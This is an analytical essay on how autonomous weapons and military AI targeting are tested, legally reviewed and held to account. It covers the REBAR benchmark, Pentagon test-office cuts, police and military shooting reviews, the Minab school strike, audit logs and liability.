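Copies of the same software share the same weaknesses, which can mislead testers even when every object they use is different.

A hypothetical army has 1,000 identical drones, each of which judges ten objects a day. In ordinary weather they make no mistakes. On one day in 1,000, a dust storm covers the region and every drone misjudges one of its ten objects. The storm causes 1,000 errors, so the long-run average is one error a day, or one in 10,000 judgements.

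A 100-day trial has a 90% chance of missing the storm. If it does, the testers will record a million judgements without an error and, using the 3/*n* rule, report a failure rate of at most three in a million. The true rate is more than 30 times higher. Their estimate is wrong because they applied the rule to judgements instead of days. A hundred days without an error show only that errors occur on fewer than about 3% of days.

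The average also doesn't show how the wrongful attacks are spread over time. A commander has time to notice a pattern and ground the fleet if there is one wrongful attack a day, but may not if there are 1,000 in an afternoon.

People also make correlated mistakes. In Taylor's dispatch experiment, most officers who were falsely told of a gun fired at a person holding a phone, but 38% held fire. By contrast, a thousand copies of a detector would all return the same score for the same picture.

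One advantage of identical machines is that engineers can correct a fault in all of them at once. A police department that discovers a common error among its officers has to retrain each of them. For a weapon, the benefit depends on someone discovering the fault early and on the correction not causing a new one.

### What real exposure looks like

Waymo's driverless taxis provide some of the best data on how a machine performs in public. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

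These are the company's own figures, but they have three features that most figures on gun detectors lack. The cars record every mile, so the denominator is known. Injuries usually come to someone's attention, so the company cannot easily overlook them. The results can also be compared with the injury rate for human drivers.

Even this much driving is barely enough for rarer events. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Waymo took years to reach that scale, and after any major change to its software, it is unclear how much the older miles still count.

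The total is also weak evidence of how the cars handle situations they have rarely encountered. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Several cars had made the same kind of mistake, and it could not assume that cars in other states would do better. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

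No weapon that discriminates between people has a comparable record. A taxi company can build one by driving because nearly every mile ends safely, but an army can't justify using a weapon until it has made enough wrongful attacks to estimate its error rate. The closest substitute is to run a detector on real encounters without letting it act, and to log what it would have done. A police department could do this with body-camera video. Officers often find out what a person was holding, so researchers could check the detector's output. They would also get the count of harmless encounters that reviewers lacked in Philadelphia.

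Silent trials cannot show how people would behave towards a machine that gave them orders, or how officers would respond to its alerts. In war, the system's judgments are even harder to check, because an army may never learn whether a distant figure was a fighter. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation, where they know what every figure is because they put it there.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

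In December 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced seven contracts for its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of a military task and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The contractors build tests and simulated environments but no weapons. They include Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales.

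DARPA wants military testers to have a common language for results that they now describe in words. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in the agency's announcement (DARPA, 2024).

The most detailed public result is REBAR, a DARPA-funded benchmark that researchers from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and other organizations published in May 2026 (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). *REBAR* starts with five principles for military AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. No simulator can measure "responsible", so *REBAR* breaks each principle down in stages. The five principles lead to 43 key attributes, such as object detection, then to 121 behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter to the task, and finally to 135 observables, such as whether the drone detected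 a particular vehicle. One observable can count towards several principles.

This is the kind of specification work the sentry gun needed, and it has the same weakness, because a drone can satisfy all 135 observables and still lack a quality nobody thought to include. Some of the principles also describe duties of organizations. "Equitable", for example, requires an organization to take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, and a drone's flight log can show at most some of the results of those steps.

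Next, a tester describes a scene in ordinary language, with ranges in brackets, such as one or two vehicles between 20 and 40 metres away. A language model converts the description into a file the simulator can read. Other software can produce tens of thousands of versions by varying details such as the weather, the quality of satellite navigation and the number of bystanders. The simulator places the objects, checks that none overlap, and renders the scene while the drone's own software flies the mission.

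Testers can also give the drone perfect information about the scene in place of its vision software's output. If it still makes the wrong choice, the fault is in its decision-making rather than its perception. Testers cannot separate these two kinds of error using most accuracy figures for automated detectors.

### How REBAR rates difficulty

Each observable has a table that converts conditions into a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the published example, for spotting vehicles, the factors are time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A scene's difficulty is the *lowest* of their ratings. A scene with light rain, rated 20, has a difficulty of 20 even if the time of day is rated about 60 and the altitude about 50.

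Diller and colleagues reason that a successful test should certify a drone only for the easiest aspect of the scene. This stops a manufacturer from claiming that a drone can cope with fog because it succeeded once in light mist at noon. But the rule also gives some hard scenes a low difficulty rating. In the example table, the absence of rain is rated 10, so every dry scene has a difficulty of 10, even in thick fog at night. A drone that failed there would appear to have failed one of the simplest tasks. Users can change the tables, and a military that adopted the method would need to do so.

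They must also decide what counts as success. In the same example, the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the frames in which the vehicle is visible, and a detection counts if its score exceeds 0.35. That standard may be adequate for a search, where a person looks at the results later, but it would be far too low for using force.

### A failure that raises the score

REBAR combines these results into an Autonomy Readiness Level by dropping every observable the drone failed and taking the lowest difficulty among the rest. REBAR separately reports the share of observables passed, which it calls "confidence". This is a pass rate, not confidence in the statistical sense, and a single successful run gives 100%.

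The table below reworks an example from the paper, with three observables and two runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item (difficulty 30) | Passed | Failed |
| Medium item (difficulty 50) | Passed | Passed |
| Hard item (difficulty 80) | Passed | Passed |
| Score: lowest difficulty passed | 30 | 50 |
| "Confidence": share passed | 100% | 67% |

The drone did worse in the second run, and its score rose from 30 to 50. By the same rule, a drone that failed both the easy and the medium items would score 80, with a confidence of 33%. The two runs in the table average to a score of 40 and a confidence of 83%.

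Diller and colleagues chose this approach because it tracks successes and failures separately. A reader who looks at both numbers will not be misled, but procurement rules often reduce a test to one number. If an army required a score of at least 45, the flawless run would fail and the flawed one would pass.

One fix would be to report the highest difficulty up to which the drone passed every item. The first run would then score 80, and the second would score zero because the drone failed the easiest item. A zero is appropriate if that item is "do not mark a target beside a child", even though the drone passed two harder ones.

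A weighting scheme can also distort a result. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that good measures of ethical qualities already exist and ask how a simulation should weight them when no person is available to do it. They propose giving more weight to measures that vary across scenarios. If casualties are high in every scenario, they reason, casualties help less in choosing between options and should count for less.

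That is sensible for ranking options that would all kill the same number of people, but it is a poor way to judge whether any of them is acceptable, because a test should expose uniformly high casualties. One of the paper's formulas is also meant to give less weight to a measure whose variance is similar for every course of action, but it does the opposite. It weights each measure by its entropy, which is largest when the variances are equal. With two courses of action, equal variances give an entropy of 1, while a split of 90 to 10 gives about 0.47, so the measure that distinguishes less between the options gets more than twice the weight.

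Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a human commander, who must also have approved the measures beforehand. But the commander chooses from a short list, and the weights help determine which options are on it.

### The drone that ignored bystanders

Diller and colleagues tried out REBAR on a small simulated quadcopter drone that had to search an area and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 scenes at 12 levels of difficulty by varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

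The drone was good at recognizing civilians, enemy personnel, vehicles and other objects in scenes of varying difficulty, and it usually completed the mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders near them, even in easy scenes. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone could tell civilians from enemies but failed to act on the difference, so a test of perception alone would have missed this fault. The failure is not very surprising, since the published conditions for engaging a target cover the detector's confidence, views from several angles and consistent labels, but not bystanders. Engineers could have proved that the software followed those conditions perfectly and still missed the fault. The testers found it only because they applied a requirement from outside the program.

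Simulations are more useful for ruling a system out than for approving it. If a drone endangers bystanders in simple simulated scenes, there is good reason to expect it to do the same in the real world. Passing all 215 scenes would have been weaker evidence, because the drone's failure rate could still have been about 1.4% overall and, with an average of 18 scenes at each level of difficulty, about 15% at any one level.

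More runs would shrink those numbers but would not make the simulation more realistic. The simulator builds its scenes from a library of digital models. If the library contains no man waving a white cloth at waist height, no number of runs will show how the drone treats him. Diller and colleagues also list faults that they cannot measure in simulation, such as an unreliable kill switch or physical tampering by an enemy. Experts must do a lot of work to write and update their tables, and so far they have published results for only one drone. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models that advise commanders, similarly concludes that benchmarks are necessary but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in real conditions.

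Researchers could measure how much the simulation leaves out by flying the same drone over a training ground, with actors as bystanders, and comparing its scores there with its scores in the simulation. Until someone does, nobody knows how well a readiness level predicts the drone's performance in real use, just as nobody knows how well an officer's simulator score predicts what happens on duty.

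### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts while the weapon is still under study or development. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policies. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Pentagon's directive calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

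A lawyer reviewing most weapons can rely on fairly stable facts, such as a shell's blast radius. Whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians depends on error rates, which vary with place, season and software version. A lawyer therefore cannot tell from a single figure such as "95% accurate" whether the weapon is lawful anywhere. The lawyer needs engineers' proofs about the system's rules, results from trials of its perception, and some reason to think that the trials resembled the intended use.

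The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows for a conditional answer. A reviewer could, for example, approve a weapon against radars at sea but refuse it near towns. A monitor could then enforce those conditions as limits, though this works only if they match what testers examined.

Retraining is the hardest part to handle, because a detector that learns from new images every month is arguably a new weapon every month, and no legal office could repeat a full review that often. The directive requires a fresh review after substantial changes, so someone has to decide which changes are substantial. It would be reasonable to rerun a fixed set of trials after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if any result worsened, though this would still miss errors on images outside the fixed set.

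The treaty does not prescribe a procedure or require a state to publish its findings, so outsiders rarely see how strict a review was. It also covers only weapons of war, so a police department that buys an armed robot has no equivalent treaty duty. The UN's call for careful evaluation of non-lethal weapons is nonbinding guidance that a city council may not know about.

### The Pentagon's test office

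Legal reviewers and commanders depend on independent checks of a manufacturer's claims. In 1983, the US Congress created an office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions, so it deals directly with whether a test resembles actual use.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to follow, some in fields they did not know, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

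Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross give figures from the audit in a letter of 12 August (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. That is nearly six programmes for each civilian post, up from about two, though military staff also work in the office. The letter is political and calls the cuts a "purge". The GAO letter accompanying the audit is more cautious and cites several factors behind the shorter oversight list.

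The list matters for autonomous weapons because many programmes never reach it. The middle tier of acquisition, a faster route, lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were under the office's oversight in February 2026, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. Staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid realistic testing. This is a concern rather than a finding, but the plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command make it more pressing.

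The Pentagon defends the cuts by saying they save money, more than $300 million a year according to Hegseth's order. Simulation might also let a smaller staff test more. In December 2025 GAO recommended wider use of digital twins (detailed computer models of real equipment) and earlier involvement of testers. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to Warren and Norcross it had carried out none of them by August. Simulation still requires people to notice that a scene is unrealistic or that a score rises when a drone fails.

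By the end of July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that members of Congress sent a letter demanding an explanation. The law quoted in the letter requires an unclassified version for Congress, which is not quite the same as requiring it to be posted online. But researchers, allied governments and soldiers' families used the public reports to learn whether a weapon had failed its tests. Without them, most people outside the Pentagon can judge an autonomous weapon only by what the military and the manufacturer choose to tell them.

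## Records and review after force is used

A shooting by an American police officer can lead to a criminal case, a disciplinary review by the department, and a civil lawsuit by the victim or the family. A criminal jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil jury or a disciplinary board usually needs to find only that the allegation is more likely true than not. A criminal jury can therefore acquit an officer whom the department has already dismissed.

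### The officer's account and the video

All three inquiries must establish what the officer perceived, and the officer is the main source. Officers can decline to talk to detectives, but a department can order them to answer its questions or lose their jobs. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using answers obtained under that threat. Departments therefore keep these interviews out of the criminal case, and the criminal investigators may never get the officer's fullest account.

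An honest account can also be wrong. Baldwin and colleagues cite a survey of 157 officers, conducted within a few weeks of a shooting, in which 84% reported diminished sound and 74% said they had acted with little or no conscious thought. An officer in that state might sincerely report that nobody shouted "it's a phone" when someone had.

Body-worn video helps investigators check an officer's account, but a chest camera has a different view from the officer's eyes. It can record a hand the officer never looked at, or miss one that the officer's own arms blocked. Departments disagree about whether officers should watch the video before giving a statement. Watching first may correct their memory, but it also lets them fit their story to the video. Investigators can take one statement before showing the video and another afterward, which records what the officer remembered unaided and still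 allows corrections.

A recording can contradict written reports about a use of force. In October 2014, Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot the teenager Laquan McDonald 16 times. Officers' reports described McDonald as advancing with a knife, but dashboard camera video showed him veering away. The city released the video 13 months later, and in 2018 a jury convicted Van Dyke of second-degree murder.

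*Graham* bars judging force in hindsight, so reviewers may not hold it against an officer that the object turned out to be a phone. Video makes hindsight harder to avoid, because a viewer can pause and replay a movement that lasted half a second. In experiments published in 2016 by the psychologist Eugene Caruso and colleagues, people who watched a shooting in slow motion judged it more deliberate than people who watched it at normal speed. The bar on hindsight limits blame, but a department can still use everything it later learns to improve training.

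### How often reviewers find fault

American police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year. The criminologist Philip Stinson counted roughly 140 officers charged with murder or manslaughter over on-duty shootings between 2005 and early 2021, about one for every hundred deaths. Courts had convicted 44 of them, some of lesser offences. Chicago's agency for reviewing police shootings examined 409 between 2007 and 2015 and upheld allegations against officers in two.

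Low rates of shootings ruled unjustified do not by themselves prove that reviewers are too lenient, since many of the people police shoot are armed and dangerous. But they do not measure officers' mistakes. In Philadelphia, officers mistook a harmless object or movement for a weapon in about 8% of cases. If reviewers found all of those mistakes reasonable, the official share of unjustified shootings would be zero. An engineer who used review outcomes as the human benchmark for a machine would therefore greatly underestimate how often people make mistakes.

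### Military inquiries and the Kabul strike

Military reviews are less independent. A commander usually orders the inquiry and appoints an officer to gather evidence, and commanders then decide any punishment. Investigators often cannot visit the site, and foreign victims of combat can rarely sue in American courts. An honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, because the main crimes require intent or knowledge.

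On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, US forces tracked a white Toyota for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile from a drone. They said they had stopped an attack, and the most senior US general called the strike "righteous". Journalists found that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. On 17 September the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

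The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but he thought this would have been easy to miss in real time. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view. In December the defense secretary accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

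That outcome was typical. The journalist Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State and found no record of wrongdoing or discipline in any of them. The 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people, was an exception in that the military disciplined 16 of its personnel, though it prosecuted none. Said's findings are still useful because they separate what went wrong from who deserved punishment, and a machine's designers need to know what went wrong even when nobody deserved punishment.

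### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, and the county prosecutor later put the number at 156.

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, a legal journal, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the building gained playgrounds, bright paint and a fence separating it from the base. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. A preliminary American inquiry concluded within weeks that US forces were probably responsible and that old data had caused the error.

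*The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) discusses the law and what an inquiry should ask. It also mentions the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military site. Defenders must keep civilians away from military objectives where feasible, but their failure to do so would not release an attacker from the duty to check the target.

No published investigation has established what part AI played. Unnamed officials and other sources have given several accounts:

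- Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they put down to a common kind of human mistake.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also attributes it to people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the label.
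- People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven software had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarizes the report, adds that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

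These accounts are compatible, because people created the false label years before the strike and software that read it could have passed it on. It is still unknown whether staff with hours to check each target would have noticed the playground.

Before the strike on a school in Minab, the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly shown users warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials bypassed them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, a technology site, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. Officials told Allam that the Pentagon's abandoned programme for reducing civilian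 harm, launched in 2022, would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the past year.

The official inquiry has moved slowly. In April, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Yet the military had evidence almost immediately that its forces had struck the school's location, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May the head of Central Command would say only that the inquiry had "correlated" the attack with an American missile.

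In September, independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that no missile had strayed from the base, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the report. The experts wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so they could not examine the American records. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

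By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings or a release date. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, objects that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after an attack gravely harms civilians.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software that compared target lists with public maps might well have flagged the school. A much simpler rule that blocked any target whose record nobody had renewed in the past two years might also have flagged it. That rule needs only the date of the last renewal, but it would protect nobody if a hurried user could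 switch it off.

### What an audit log must hold

An officer who shoots the wrong person can explain what they thought they saw, but when a machine decides, investigators have to rely on an audit log, a protected record of the system's sensor data, conclusions and actions. They use each part of the log to answer a different question.

| What the log holds | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
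| Raw sensor data, starting well before the shot | Whether the phone was recognizable, and what happened earlier |
| Software version and settings | Whether testers had examined this version |
| Scores for every label | Whether "phone" came a close second to "handgun" |
| Thresholds, and who set them | How certain the machine had to be |
| The result of every rule | Which rule permitted force, and which values were unknown |
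| Target data, with source and date | Whether the machine relied on an old label |
| Human inputs, and what was on the screen | Who approved, overrode or dismissed a warning, and how fast |
| Occasions when the machine held fire | How often it gets decisions right |

Designers tend to leave out the last row because nothing seems to have happened. Without it, a military could not calculate a false-positive rate, which Philadelphia's reviewers also could not do.

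The log must also record the system's authority to use force. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent existed and had permission to use a system, but not who was legally responsible for it or whether anyone had validly granted its authority. For a weapon, the log must therefore include the order and the name of the officer who issued it.

Investigators need to know that nobody has edited the log. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number that a program calculates from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

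*fingerprint*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *fingerprint*ₙ₋₁).

Here H is a function whose output changes completely if even one character of its input changes. Anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate every later fingerprint. If an outside body holds a copy of the latest fingerprint from before the alteration, the mismatch will reveal the change. This protects entries after the system has written them, but it cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded.

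Some weapons destroy themselves and their logs when they attack. They would have to transmit the essential entries before impact, and jamming may block the transmission.

The same machine log can be used in criminal, disciplinary and civil inquiries, because the right to silence does not protect it as it may protect an officer's account. But the army may classify the log, and the manufacturer may claim that parts of it are trade secrets.

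### What a log cannot show

With the sensor data and the exact software, engineers can rerun the decision and also change one thing at a time. Suppose the detector gave a man's phone a handgun score of 0.97. If the score falls to 0.20 when engineers blur the phone, the detector was responding to the object. If it falls only to 0.90, most of the score came from something else in the picture, such as the man's posture.

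Such tests show what a score depended on, but not why. A neural network multiplies the values in an image by millions of numbers it learned in training. A log could record every multiplication and still not give a lawyer a reason to assess, such as "he pulled it from his waistband." Some programs highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, but these pictures can mislead. In 2018 the computer scientist Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that several such methods produced much the same picture after the researchers scrambled the network's learned numbers.

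A log and a working copy of the software may well be better evidence of what caused a decision to use force than an officer's testimony. Investigators can rerun the software many times with small changes to the inputs, but they can't repeat an officer's decision that way, and the officer's own explanation is not fully reliable. The log and software are less useful for judging whether the decision was justified, because a court can assess whether an officer's beliefs were reasonable, and a detector has no beliefs to assess.

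A log also leaves out much about the people involved. It may show that a reviewer pressed "approve" after four seconds, but not whether they had noticed anything. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A log also cannot establish that the rules were right or that the dead man had been harmless, so investigators still need to interview witnesses and visit the scene.

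### One wrongful shooting with four possible causes

A man who is hard of hearing walks towards a military checkpoint at dusk with a phone in his hand. He doesn't react to a spoken warning, and an autonomous sentry gun shoots him dead. The commander's orders allowed the gun to fire only at someone pointing a firearm at the post, and only at a score of 0.95 or more. The same death could have any of these causes:

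| Cause | What investigators find | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Score 0.97, in conditions that testers had covered | Officials who accepted the known error rate, or a manufacturer that misreported it |
| Bad rule | Score 0.03, but a second rule permitted fire at anyone who ignored a warning | Whoever wrote the rule, and the lawyer and commander who approved it |
| Bad threshold | Score 0.62, with the threshold set to 0.60 | Whoever changed the setting, and whoever let them do so without approval |
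| Bad deployment | Score 0.97, but testers had cleared the gun only for daylight | The commander who used it at dusk, or whoever failed to pass on the restriction |

Engineers can identify the bad threshold by rerunning the decision with the threshold set to 0.95, which makes the gun hold fire. They can identify the bad rule by deleting it and rerunning the decision. Neither change prevents the shot in the cases of perception error and bad deployment, whose logs are identical. To distinguish these two, investigators must compare the log with the test reports and the conditions of approval, so the army has to keep both for each software version.

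"Answering" can mean prison, dismissal or paying compensation, which have different requirements. A commander who knew about the daylight restriction and ignored it might face a criminal charge for recklessness. Officials who accepted a tested error rate of one in 10,000 probably would not face one, even though their choice made some wrongful deaths likely.

Compensation is also uncertain. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), an American military contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations, but the family of someone killed usually has no court in which to claim it. The family of someone killed by a police robot would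 be in a better position, since they could sue the manufacturer, and also the city if the city's policy caused a constitutional violation.

Real cases rarely have a single cause. The reports about Minab describe an old label, dismissed warnings and hurried checks, spread over many years and several offices. When that many people contribute, each can blame someone else. An army could reduce this problem by naming one official in advance for each row of the table and recording the names in the log.

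### From a "reasonable officer" to a "reasonable system"

Courts could try to judge a machine as they judge an officer, by comparing it with a reasonable system in the same position. Part of this test works well for machines, because a log records the facts available at the time more fully than memory does.

The allowance for split-second decisions doesn't transfer, because a machine's designers chose its rules and threshold months earlier, at their desks.

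The rule against judging a use of force in hindsight applies to an autonomous system only until its first mistake. Courts judge each officer's error largely on its own, because one officer mistaking a phone for a gun is little evidence that another will. When a sentry gun makes that mistake, its owner learns that every copy may make it too. If a second man were shot in the same way a week later, the owner would already have known about the fault. Blycha and colleagues make the related legal point that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. An owner therefore cannot excuse a shooting by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly what the software would do.

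Comparing a system with other systems causes the most trouble. If every detector on the market mistakes phones for weapons at dusk, a court might find an armed system that does the same reasonable because it is no worse than its peers. A widespread error can justify leniency toward human officers, since police departments can hire only humans, but if all the machines make the same error at dusk, that is a reason to keep all of them out of service then.

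Critics cited by Baldwin and colleagues argue that the standard applied to human officers lacks a basis in evidence and relies too much on the general dangers of policing. One proposal is for courts to give more weight to an officer's training and experience, and to whether the officer followed training and policy. Baldwin and colleagues consider this valuable but note that little evidence connects those factors with performance. The equivalent question for a machine is whether it was operating under conditions covered in testing, which investigators could check more easily.

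This suggests that courts should judge whether the organization acted reasonably. They would ask whether a careful army or police department would have released that version of the software, with those test results and that threshold, for use in that place. Calling the machine unreasonable would achieve little, because it cannot pay damages or be imprisoned. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's similar argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

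Lawmakers could go further and impose strict liability, under which the owner pays for a wrongful shooting even if it took all reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question for AI agents, and warn that owners without good tools for managing the risk may stop using such agents. Deterring the use of machines that shoot people may be an advantage. The law could also apply strict liability to compensation and a reasonableness test to punishment.

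### The Senate committee's 2026 text

US law may soon require some of these records. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that systems would have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and let people intervene or stop the systems. A new repository would hold records of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

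"Data" and "logic" would cover much of the log described above. Engineers can easily record the logic of an explicit rule, but the term is harder to apply to a neural network, whose logic nobody can read. The Pentagon would have to decide whether keeping the scores and a working copy of the software is enough. Because the text covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, it might also apply to tools like Maven.

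The repository may be the more valuable part. Near misses are more common than wrongful attacks, and they kill no one. A report that a sentry gun had briefly classified a phone as a pistol could lead engineers to the fault before anyone died. The report would also make it harder for an army to claim that the first shooting was unforeseeable, which might discourage units from filing reports.

The text largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text would also make the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

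The committee-approved text becomes law only if the full Senate and the House of Representatives agree on a bill that includes it and the president signs the bill. The same draft would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command still included plans in case Congress did not authorize one, which suggests that the bill had not yet passed.
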